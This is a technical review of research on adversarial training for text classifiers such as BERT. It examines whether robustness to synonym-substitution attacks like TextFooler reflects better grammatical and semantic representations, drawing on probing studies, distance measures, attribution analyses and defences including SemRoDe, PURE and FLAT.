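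Probes on earlier layers show that even normally trained classifiers keep most of the grammar in their middle layers and lose it near the output, where the network only has to produce a label. Parsing scores peaked at the eighth of BERT's 12 layers for every model. At that layer, the adversarial models scored at least a point higher than the normally trained ones, and the adversarial model trained on DBpedia reached 86.3, 1.4 points above the original BERT. Scores then fell, most steeply in the last two layers, and the adversarial lead grew to 4.2 points on AG's News and 7.6 on MR.

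### How far a few words dominate

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that normal fine-tuning teaches BERT to rely on a few highly predictive words. Each layer of BERT updates a word's vector with a weighted average over all the words in the sentence, so the sentiment of a word like "stunning" can spread until it dominates every vector. They tested this in two ways that don't depend on any linguistic theory of grammar.

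For the low-rank test, they stacked the word vectors of a sentence at one layer into a matrix with one row per word. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple layers of pattern, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

$$H=\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of word vectors, the entries of $u_i$ show how much of that direction each word contains, and $\sigma_i$ is the direction's overall strength. Keeping only the first term makes every word's vector a multiple of the same direction. In an invented two-dimensional example, the vectors are (2, 0) for "acting", (1, 0) for "was", (0, 1) for "not" and (3, 0) for "wonderful". The strongest direction is horizontal, so the approximation leaves three of the words unchanged and turns "not" into (0, 0). A classifier that relies only on "wonderful" will give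 the same answer as before, but one that uses "not" may change its answer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues took each layer in turn, kept only the first one or two terms, passed the result to the next layer and measured the classifier's accuracy. The adversarial models lost more accuracy than the normal ones, especially when the approximation was at a middle layer. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training produces richer representations that encode more information. A more cautious reading is that the adversarial classifier's predictions depend on more directions, though the test doesn't show that the extra directions encode grammar.

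The result also shows that robustness can be specific to one kind of perturbation. Training against worst-case shifts of the input vectors made the classifier more fragile to damage inside the network.

The influence graphs measure how strongly each word affects the others. They take several steps to build:

1. For every pair of words, compute how fast the length of word $i$'s vector at layer $l$ changes as the input vector $x_j$ of word $j$ changes:

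$$S^{l}_{ij}=\Big\|\frac{\partial \|h^{l}_i\|}{\partial x_j}\Big\|$$

2. Take the word with the greatest total influence as the root.
3. Rescale the scores so that the influences on each word add up to 1.
4. Find the tree that starts from the root, reaches every word and has the greatest total influence along its links.
5. Record the tree's depth and its branching factor, which is the largest number of words attached directly to any one word.

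If one word dominates, all the others attach to it and the tree has a depth of 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues give three film-review sentences as examples. The normal model's trees all had this shape, with "tentative", "stunning" and "price" as the roots, while the adversarial model's trees had depths of 2, 3 and 2. Averaged over the validation texts, the adversarial model's trees were also deeper and branched less at every layer.

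They confirmed the pattern with a measure that does not involve choosing a tree. It is based on splitting the words of a sentence into two groups so that the total influence between the groups is as large as possible. That total tends to be large when a few dominant words form one group and the rest form the other. Finding the best split is computationally hard, but the largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the influence scores, gives an upper limit on the total. This eigenvalue rose in the higher layers, and it exceeded the original BERT's values by more in the normal models than in the adversarial ones.

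Adversarial training plausibly has this effect because spreading the decision over several words makes the classifier more robust. If a single word decides the label, a small shift in that word's vector can reverse the prediction. However, a deeper tree is not necessarily a better analysis of the sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not compare the influence trees with correct parses, and in many film reviews "stunning" is the word that matters most.

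### How far the result extends

Ebrahimi and colleagues treated vector shifts as a way to improve ordinary accuracy and transfer. They did not train their models on word substitutions or attack them with synonyms, so the study can't show whether a model that resists TextFooler also retains grammatical information.

They also fine-tuned each model only once. Every figure is an average over the ten best checkpoints from that run, which smooths out fluctuations within it but does not show how much a second run would differ. They chose the size of the vector shifts, from four options, by looking at scores on Marvin and Linzen's tests, which gave the adversarial models an advantage on those tests. On SUBJ, AG's News and MR, the adversarial models' average lead was 12 points on Marvin and Linzen's tests but only 3 on BLiMP's. The two sets of tests also use different sentences, so the choice of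 shift size may not explain the whole gap, but 3 points is the safer estimate.

The comparison also had no control with random shifts or another form of regularisation. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect that other regularisers would bring similar benefits. If so, the preserved grammar results from gentler fine-tuning in general and has no special connection with robustness. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a language model much larger than BERT.

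Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, found that the benefits of vector shifts depend on the task. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy by 1.2 points on SST-2 and 0.9 on MNLI, but lowered it by 3.4 points on HellaSWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning. The adversarial shifts changed the vectors that BERT passes to its final classifier on SST-2 and MNLI, but on HellaSWAG they caused the classifier to make errors while changing those vectors no more than random noise did. Training on such shifts therefore puts little pressure on BERT itself to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues' four tasks are all ordinary text classification, where the shifts probably do reach the representation, so their findings may not extend to harder tasks.

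For actual word substitutions, some evidence points the other way. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on IMDB to withstand synonym swaps and tracked how far its weights moved from their pre-trained values. The distance kept growing during training and was larger at the end when the training put more weight on robustness. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning "suffers severely from catastrophic forgetting", meaning that the new task overwrites what the model learned before.

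The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A network's weights can move far with little change in what it computes, and Dong and colleagues, who ran no grammar tests, concede that distance between weights is an imperfect guide. They point out that adversarial fine-tuning often takes several times as many steps as normal fine-tuning, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same 6,000 steps.

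Dong and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, rewards the model when its output for texts with the same label stays predictable from the original BERT's output. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, accuracy rose from 74.8% with plain adversarial training to 77.2% with RIFT, and under PWWS it rose from 68.3% to 70.1%. RoBERTa gained about 3 points under each attack. Pre-trained knowledge therefore seems to help a model withstand synonym substitutions, which supports a mild form of the better-understanding explanation. But RIFT added much less than plain adversarial training, which had already raised normal BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 38.1% to 74.8%.

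### Word swaps and vector shifts compared

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT with both approaches and attacked the resulting models with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. Their two embedding-based methods are PGD-AT, which trains on the worst shift it can find, and LDS, which penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and shifted vectors. They also included back-translation, which creates extra training texts by translating reviews into another language and back. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks (lower is better) and accuracy on unaltered reviews.

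| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| A2T word swaps | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| BERT-Attack word swaps | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Vector shifts, LDS | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| Vector shifts, PGD-AT | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |

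Training on shifted word vectors (PGD-AT) barely helped against word swaps on MR and made the classifier easier to attack on IMDB. It improved accuracy on unaltered reviews, including Yelp reviews that the models had not trained on. Training on word swaps made the models more robust but less accurate. If these results hold generally, the models in which Ebrahimi and colleagues found preserved grammar may not have been robust to synonyms.

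The result may not hold generally, because it probably depends on the size of the shifts. Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003, while Ebrahimi and colleagues tried limits from 0.1 to 0.4. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, FreeLB's vector shifts did make BERT more robust to TextFooler on IMDB. The A2T figures also conflict with earlier ones. Here A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%, but it lowered that rate in the paper that introduced the method.

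The paper gives too little attention to its back-translation result. On IMDB, back-translation protected the classifier best by a wide margin, without searching for the classifier's mistakes and with almost no loss of accuracy. Because back-translation can rephrase whole sentences, single-word synonyms can't fully explain the gain.

Altinisik and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a representation. For each part of speech, they found the neurons most closely associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many belonged to that part of speech. For adjectives, 2 of 15 words matched in plain BERT and 6 of 10 with PGD-AT. For past-tense verbs, all 5 matched in plain BERT and none with either embedding-based method. Across the eight categories they report, 33 of 71 words matched in plain BERT, 40 of 76 with LDS and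 48 of 73 with PGD-AT.

The researchers conclude that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons, and they credit these neurons for the better accuracy on new texts. The evidence is thin. Many of the categories are based on five or ten words. In a follow-up test that used only the ten highest-ranked neurons to predict the part of speech, plain BERT scored 34.2%, LDS 38.6% and PGD-AT 35.3%. PGD-AT had the most specialised neurons but was hardly better than plain BERT. The models in this part of the study were also trained to label parts of speech, not sentiment, so they are a poor guide to the sentiment classifiers in the table.

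The neuron analysis did not include any model trained on word swaps, so it can't show whether word swaps and vector shifts lead to different representations. Their opposite effects on robustness and accuracy suggest that they do, but a difference in the final classifier could produce the same pattern.

### Objections to probing

A trained probe can find information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained an LSTM only on MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an LSTM trained on the same number of pairs not selected for tense.

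Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When the LSTM started from random vectors instead, a probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. But some models stored information irrelevant to the task even without pre-trained vectors. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues labeled strings of letters by their first letter alone and inserted the letter "c" at random. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance.

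The same may be true of the parsing results. Adversarial training may have disturbed BERT's knowledge of grammar less, and the classifier might still ignore that knowledge when choosing a label. Shuffling and the low-rank test are better evidence of what the classifier uses, since both measure changes in its predictions. Neither isolates grammar, however, so there is no direct evidence that the adversarial classifiers use the extra grammatical information that the probes found.

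Probes for grammar may also pick up on meaning. Anyone who sees the words "critic", "praised" and "film" can guess how they fit together without knowing English grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues but kept the grammar the same by replacing many words in their test sentences with invented ones that have the right endings, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the altered ones.

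One probe had to recover the links between words, ignoring their direction. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that sees each word separately. The other, called a structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ so that

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\approx d_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them in the parse. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over a simple baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks grammar, because a probe trained only on real words may simply cope badly with invented ones.

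If this objection is right, the adversarial models' lead in parsing could come from information about word meaning rather than grammar. If a few sentiment words dominate the last layer of a normal classifier, the vectors there hold less information about every other word. An adversarial model that keeps more of each word's identity would give the probe more clues from meaning, which would raise the parsing score even if the model kept no more grammatical information. Minimal-pair tests are less prone to this problem, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that researchers who use them have usually taken care to separate grammar from meaning.

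The structure a probe finds can also be unstable. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, replaced up to three words per sentence with WordNet synonyms chosen to preserve the sentence's grammar. They generated several versions of each sentence and kept the one on which the probe did worst. According to their summary, the share of links that the probe recovered fell by more than half. With two swaps, it fell by 16 to 28 points for BERT, depending on the layer, although the vectors for the original and altered sentences remained similar.

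The probes may be partly to blame, since they were networks with around 10 million parameters and could have overfitted to their training sentences. Many of the swaps were also odd, such as "trachea cubicle" for "windpipe cell", and the method did not require them to preserve meaning. But if the parse that a probe reads from BERT changes whenever someone replaces a noun, a high score on ordinary sentences is weak evidence that BERT represents their structure reliably. Adversarial training might make the parse more stable, which would be a real improvement in how the model represents sentence structure, but La Malfa and colleagues tested only models trained without it.

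They did find that fine-tuning BERT on film reviews weakened the structure that a probe could recover, which matches Ebrahimi and colleagues' results for normal training. They also tested counter-fitted word vectors, which scored lower than the originals on every grammar task and were just as unstable under word swaps. Moving synonyms closer together can therefore remove grammatical information without making the remaining information more reliable.

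The agreement between trained probes and minimal pairs makes Ebrahimi and colleagues' case look stronger, but the two may not measure the same ability. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared how well probes could recover a parse with how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs. The parsing scores did not significantly predict overall BLiMP results. They also looked at individual sentences in which the right answer depends on one link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and checked whether the probe found that link and whether the model chose the right sentence. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

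Parsing scores significantly predicted success on only one kind of pair, anaphora agreement, the rule behind the largest gap between Ebrahimi and colleagues' models. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that even this link is a coincidence, because a control probe unrelated to grammar could also predict results on one of BLiMP's grammar tests. Their study compares unrelated models, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' models all started from the same BERT, and the two measures may well move together in that case. None of the 32 models had undergone adversarial fine-tuning, so this possibility remains untested beyond BERT.

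## Distances between representations of original and edited texts

Probes test what information a representation contains. Researchers can also edit a text and measure how far its representation moves, which requires no extra training or theory of grammar. If robust training makes a classifier's representations reflect meaning better, replacing a word with a synonym should barely move the representation, while replacing it with an antonym should still move it far.

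### Measuring a move

Two measures are common. For representations $h$ and $h'$, the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance are

$$\|h-h'\|=\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-h'_k)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Cosine distance does not depend on vector length. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, although their Euclidean distance is 2.

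A small distance after a synonym swap means little on its own. Dividing every vector by 10 and multiplying the final layer's weights by 10 would shrink all Euclidean distances tenfold without changing any predictions. A network that maps every text to the same point would have zero distance after every synonym swap, but it couldn't tell one class from another.

A more useful measure is the distance to a meaning-changing edit divided by the distance to a meaning-preserving one. In an invented example, the original sentence is "The acting is good", and each edit replaces "good" with a synonym, "great" or "terrific", or with the antonym, "bad". The substitutions used for training included "great" but not "terrific".

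| Model | Distance to "great" | Distance to "terrific" | Distance to "bad" | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Reduced sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Learned substitutions | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 15 and 1.5 |
| Better understanding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 15 and 15 |

All three robust models look equally good on "great". Only the ratio shows that the second model has also stopped responding to "bad", and the last two models differ only on the unseen synonym.

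Even this ratio doesn't show which differences the classifier uses. With two labels, the final layer in effect computes $w\cdot h+b$ and picks a label by the sign. If $w=(1,0)$, moving a representation by (0, 3) leaves the score unchanged, while moving it by (0.2, 0) can flip the label of a text near the boundary. Distances just before the final layer may also add little to what the predictions already show, because texts with the same predicted label tend to lie close together there.

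### Training that pulls attacked texts closer

Some defences make closeness an explicit goal. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, trained BERT to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors before fine-tuning it on any labels. Their loss for text $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

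Here $z_i$ is the vector of the original text and $z_i'$ is the vector of its attacked version. The sum runs over the attacked version and a large store of other texts, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a text is much more similar to its attacked version than to the other texts, so mapping every text to the same vector would not minimise it.

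The attack that produces $z_i'$ is designed to increase this loss. It calculates the direction in which moving the text's vector would raise the loss most, picks the word with the greatest influence, and chooses the replacement that moves the vector furthest in that direction. It then repeats the process with further words. Meng and colleagues also used a version of this attack for ordinary adversarial training, generating new attacked texts for every batch.

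Contrastive training followed by normal fine-tuning only modestly reduced TextFooler's success rate, from 99.0% to 87.8% on IMDB and from 87.6% to 80.7% on AG's News. Adversarial training alone reduced it more, to 75.3% on IMDB and 25.1% on AG's News. Combining the two methods reduced it slightly further, to 74.4% and 23.5%.

In each cell of the next table, the first number is the average distance from a text to its attacked version, and the second is the average distance to unrelated texts.

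| Dataset | Normal | Contrastive, then normal | Adversarial | Contrastive, then adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 2.4, 3.9 | 1.8, 4.0 | 0.7, 4.1 | 0.7, 4.4 |
| Yelp | 3.5, 3.7 | 2.9, 4.0 | 0.7, 3.2 | 0.5, 3.4 |
| IMDB | 3.0, 3.7 | 2.3, 3.8 | 0.6, 3.4 | 0.6, 3.8 |
| DBpedia | 2.8, 4.8 | 2.3, 5.1 | 0.4, 4.9 | 0.4, 5.2 |

Adversarial training cut the distance between original texts and their attacked versions by 70% or more, while unrelated texts stayed almost as far apart as before or moved slightly further apart. This rules out the simplest form of the reduced-sensitivity explanation, in which training moves all texts closer together. But unrelated texts differ in nearly every word, so a model could keep a review of a thriller far from a review of a restaurant and still place "The acting is good" next to "The acting is bad". Meng and colleagues did not measure the distance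 between original texts and versions edited to change their meaning.

The distances to attacked texts are also biased in favour of the robust models, because the attack that produced those texts targeted the normal model. In a separate test on AG's News, TextFooler texts made against the normal model fooled the contrastively trained one only 19.7% of the time, but attacking that model directly succeeded on 80.7% of articles. A direct attack would probably also move the robust models' representations further than the measured distances suggest.

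For the normal model on Yelp, attacked reviews lay almost as far from their originals (3.5) as unrelated reviews did (3.7). Changing a few words can hardly alter a review's content that much, so the distance probably reflects mostly the predicted label, which a successful attack flips by definition. The short distances after adversarial training may then be just another sign that the predictions no longer flip.

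### Aligning groups of texts

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, observed that attacked texts form groups of their own in BERT's representation space, apart from the original texts. Their defence brings the two groups together without matching each text to its own attacked version. It adds to the usual classification loss a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

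$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')]+\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,a)]$$

In this formula, $h$ and $h'$ are representations of original texts, $a$ and $a'$ are representations of attacked texts, and $k$ measures similarity, which falls with distance. The penalty is zero when the original texts are, on average, as similar to the attacked texts as the texts within each group are to one another.

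Formento and colleagues attacked a tenth of the training texts once, at the start of training. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 13.8% to 39.0%, and RoBERTa's from 12.0% to 54.8%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 86%. When texts altered by TextFooler were added to the training data without the penalty, BERT's accuracy under attack was only 11.8%.

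The gain persisted when BERT was trained on one attack and tested on another. It reached 38.2% under TextFooler after training on PWWS texts and 40.0% after training on BERT-Attack texts, although these attacks find substitutes in different ways and, according to Formento and colleagues, share few of them. These results are evidence against a narrow version of the learned-substitutions explanation, in which the model only memorises particular word pairs. The model could still have learned to tolerate odd replacements in general, since all the attacks tested alter words in a similar way.

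MMD compares whole groups and so ignores labels, which Formento and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose positive reviews lie at +1 and negative ones at −1, in equal numbers, and an attack moves every positive review to −1 and every negative one to +1. The original and attacked groups then have identical distributions, so the penalty is zero even though the classifier gets every attacked review wrong. The penalty itself doesn't prevent this, but SemRoDe's results show that it doesn't happen to most reviews in practice.

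The choice of distance also matters. When Formento and colleagues replaced MMD with Euclidean distance, accuracy under TextFooler was 8.0%, lower than for undefended BERT. Minimising the distance between representations therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, let alone a better representation of meaning.

When a model is trained to minimise a distance, a small value of that distance mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Formento and colleagues also report a fall in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group of points would have to move to match the other. They did not train on this distance directly, but it compares the same two groups that training had already pulled together by minimising MMD. More independent evidence has to come from edits outside the training objective, such as those made by an unfamiliar attack or, to test understanding, those that change the correct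 label.

### Antonyms in the loss

Balanced adversarial training also optimises distances, but it includes antonyms. Chen and colleagues tried two loss terms for a text $x$, its synonym version $x_s$ and its antonym version $x_a$:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\alpha\,d(x,x_s)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

The distance $d$ is based on cosine similarity and ranges from 0 to 1, and $m$ is a margin. The pairwise loss has a separately weighted term for each edit. The triplet loss depends only on how much further the antonym version is from the original than the synonym version is.

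Suppose the synonym version is 0.1 from the original and the antonym version 0.3. With a margin of 1 and the weights that worked best for BERT on MNLI ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=1.2$), the pairwise loss is $0.1+1.2\times0.7=0.94$, and the triplet loss is $0.1+1-0.3=0.8$. If the model mapped all three versions to one point, the pairwise loss would rise to 1.2 and the triplet loss to 1. The antonym term penalizes this collapse, since a loss with only the synonym term would fall to zero.

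With a margin of 1, both losses reach zero only when the synonym version is at distance zero from the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible. This is too strict when an antonym leaves the label unchanged, because the loss still pushes the antonym version away from the original.

One comparison of the resulting representations used 500 MNLI pairs, excluding neutral ones, with a synonym and an antonym version of each. A two-dimensional plot shows RoBERTa's vectors for these texts just before the classification layer. Under both normal training and SAFER, the synonym and antonym versions lie fairly close to the originals. Under balanced training, the antonym versions lie further from both the originals and the synonym versions.

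This suggests that the under-sensitivity of the normal and SAFER models is already present before the final layer. If the final layer were ignoring a clear difference in the representations, the plots should have shown the antonym versions apart from the originals. SAFER's weakness against antonyms in the attack tests is consistent with this. But the plots don't show whether SAFER moved antonym versions closer to the originals than normal training did, and Chen and colleagues report no distances that would answer this.

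The balanced models are trained with a loss that rewards this separation. Chen and colleagues conclude that distances now match human perception better, but they did not ask people to judge the edited pairs. A stronger test would use antonyms missing from the training lists, or edits that change the meaning without antonyms, such as swapping the subject and object of a sentence.

### What two-dimensional plots distort

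RoBERTa's base version represents a text with 768 numbers, and no flat picture can preserve all the distances between such vectors. Chen and colleagues used t-SNE, a method van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It turns the distances from each point $i$ into neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

and then arranges the points on a page so that near neighbours stay near neighbours as far as possible. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number the researcher chooses in advance.

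Because of this adjustment, the plot cannot show a general loss of sensitivity. If training shrank every distance to a tenth, the algorithm would shrink every $\sigma_i$ by the same factor, and the probabilities would not change. The plot would look the same apart from random variation. The adjustment also tends to spread out dense clusters and compress loose ones, so the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how much its members differ.

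Gaps between clusters are unreliable too, because the probabilities are close to zero for all distant points, however far apart they are. The layout also depends on the random starting positions and the chosen number of neighbours. Distances in the SAFER plot therefore can't be compared with distances in the plot for balanced training. If the antonym versions form separate clusters, the plot suggests that their nearest neighbours are no longer the originals, but it can't show how large the separation is.

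Meng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting average distances alongside their t-SNE plots. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE shows the shift between original and attacked texts poorly, which is one reason they use the Wasserstein distance.

### Where the sensitivity lies

If attacks succeed by moving representations in a few directions, removing those directions should make a classifier more robust. PURE, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is based on this idea. It takes the matrix $X$ of a text's final-layer word vectors and subtracts their strongest common direction $v_1$:

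$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

PURE does the reverse of the low-rank test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which kept the strongest direction and removed the rest. In the invented sentence that illustrated their test, PURE's subtraction would erase the vectors for "acting", "was" and "wonderful" and leave only the one for "not". A real model can adapt because the subtraction is applied throughout fine-tuning, so training can move useful evidence into other directions. After the subtraction, a step similar to attention mixes the word vectors, and the model then averages them.

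On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences from 92.1% to 90.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to a more even spread of the word vectors. They argue that very common words dominate the vectors' strongest direction and that attackers can exploit it.

The paper's component tests support only part of this account. Removing the direction without the mixing step gave 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, while the mixing step alone gave 16.1%. Some of the gain also comes from randomness, because PURE estimates the direction with a randomised algorithm. With an exact calculation, accuracy under attack was 24.5% on SST-2. On MRPC it was 3.9%, compared with 17.2% for the randomised version and 2.3% for normal fine-tuning. Random variation in the classifier's confidence can mislead TextFooler's search even if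 the representation is no more stable.

The sensitivity also seems to be spread over more directions in some models. For Qwen2.5, a more recent text-generation model, removing one direction raised accuracy on SST-2 from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and made no difference under PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.5% to 87.6%. The strongest directions evidently carry information the classifier needs as well as weaknesses an attacker can use. All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether PURE also weakens the response to antonyms.

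Attacked texts also have unusually unstable representations, which Tuck and Verma (2025) use to detect them in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. Their program hides up to 20 words per text, one at a time, and measures the cosine distance between the text's average final-layer vectors before and after hiding each word. A small network classifies the text as ordinary or attacked from the pattern of distances and each word's estimated importance. They tested the method on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, with three datasets and three attacks.

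When the program chose words by gradient, hiding one moved the representation by an average of 0.014 in ordinary texts and 0.028 in attacked ones. When it chose words at random, the averages were 0.013 and 0.026, almost the same ratio. TextFooler replaced about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, so 20 random words would usually include only one or two replacements. The instability therefore seems to affect the whole text, although averages over all datasets can't prove this, since attacks replace a much larger share of the words in short news articles. Tuck and Verma instead conclude that the replaced words are especially sensitive.

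This instability probably arises because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text just across the boundary between two labels. If representations change quickly there, hiding almost any word will move the text's representation a long way, whether or not the attacker changed that word. Tuck and Verma included only attacks that had fooled the model, which makes this effect stronger. Comparing attacked texts with ordinary ones that the classifier labels with equally low confidence would show how much of the instability comes from the substitutions.

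Choosing words by gradient improved detection. For TextFooler attacks on a RoBERTa classifier for AG's News, the detector was right 88.7% of the time with gradients and 77.5% with random words. However, the gradient version also gives the detector the importance scores, while the random version gives every chosen word the same score. The improvement may come from the scores rather than from any extra instability in the replaced words.

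## Which words robust classifiers rely on

Distances show how far an edit moves a representation, but not which words the prediction depends on. Word attribution gives each word a score for its contribution to the predicted label. In the simplest method, leave-one-out, the score is the confidence that the classifier loses without the word:

$$g(x_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the confidence in label $y$ for text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word. TextFooler ranks words in much the same way. Gradient × input approximates this score with less computation by multiplying each word's vector by the gradient of the confidence. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on them, and uses the linear model's weights as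 scores.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the classifier reached its prediction. Deletion tests check this by removing the highest-scoring words first and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. The average fall is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and a large value is supposed to mean that the scores identified the words the classifier relied on.

If robust training improves understanding, "wonderful" and its synonym "wondrous" should get similar scores in the same review, and words that decide the label should keep their scores. If training reduces sensitivity, all scores should shrink, including those of the deciding words. If the classifier has only learned the attacker's substitutions, scores should match only for synonym pairs that occurred in training.

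### Agreement between original and attacked texts

A classifier can keep its prediction on an attacked text but rely on different words. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a review that reads "Jacquot's Tosca is a treat". TextFooler replaced "treat" with "cure", which fooled a normally trained LSTM. An adversarially trained LSTM still labelled the review positive, but its highest-scoring word changed from "treat" to "is". Chen and Ji argue that such a model remains vulnerable because the same substitute may fool it in another sentence.

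Their remedy, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), learns an importance $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. During training, the classifier sees each word with probability $\phi$ and a blank otherwise. At test time, it multiplies each word's vector by $\phi$. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\big|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\big|$$

The first term covers prediction errors on the original and attacked texts, and a regulariser that helps a few important words stand out. The second compares the importance of each replaced word $x_i$ with that of its substitute $x'_i$. If "fantastic" had an importance of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.2 (made-up numbers), the pair would add 0.7 to the sum, so training would push the two values closer together.

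Chen and Ji trained an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets, with attacked texts from either TextFooler or PWWS. They then used Kendall's tau to compare integrated-gradients scores for the original and attacked versions of the test texts. Tau is 1 if two rankings put the words in the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows selected results for TextFooler. TREC is a set of questions sorted into six types.

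| Model and dataset | Accuracy under attack: normal | Adversarial | FLAT | Agreement (tau): normal | Adversarial | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| BERT, IMDB | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| BERT, AG's News | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| BERT, TREC | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| LSTM, TREC | 44.4% | 51.2% | 55.2% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
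| CNN, IMDB | 3.7% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Agreement between attributions rose in 14 of them, fell in 12 and stayed the same in six. Nine of the 12 falls were in BERT and DeBERTa. Higher robustness therefore doesn't imply that a classifier gives a word and its substitute similar weight, contrary to what the better-understanding explanation predicts.

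However, these averages cover all test texts, including those on which the attack succeeded. The adversarially trained BERT classified only 30.7% of attacked news articles correctly, so its agreement of 0.25 mostly describes articles it misclassified. The figure doesn't measure how often the model was right for a different reason.

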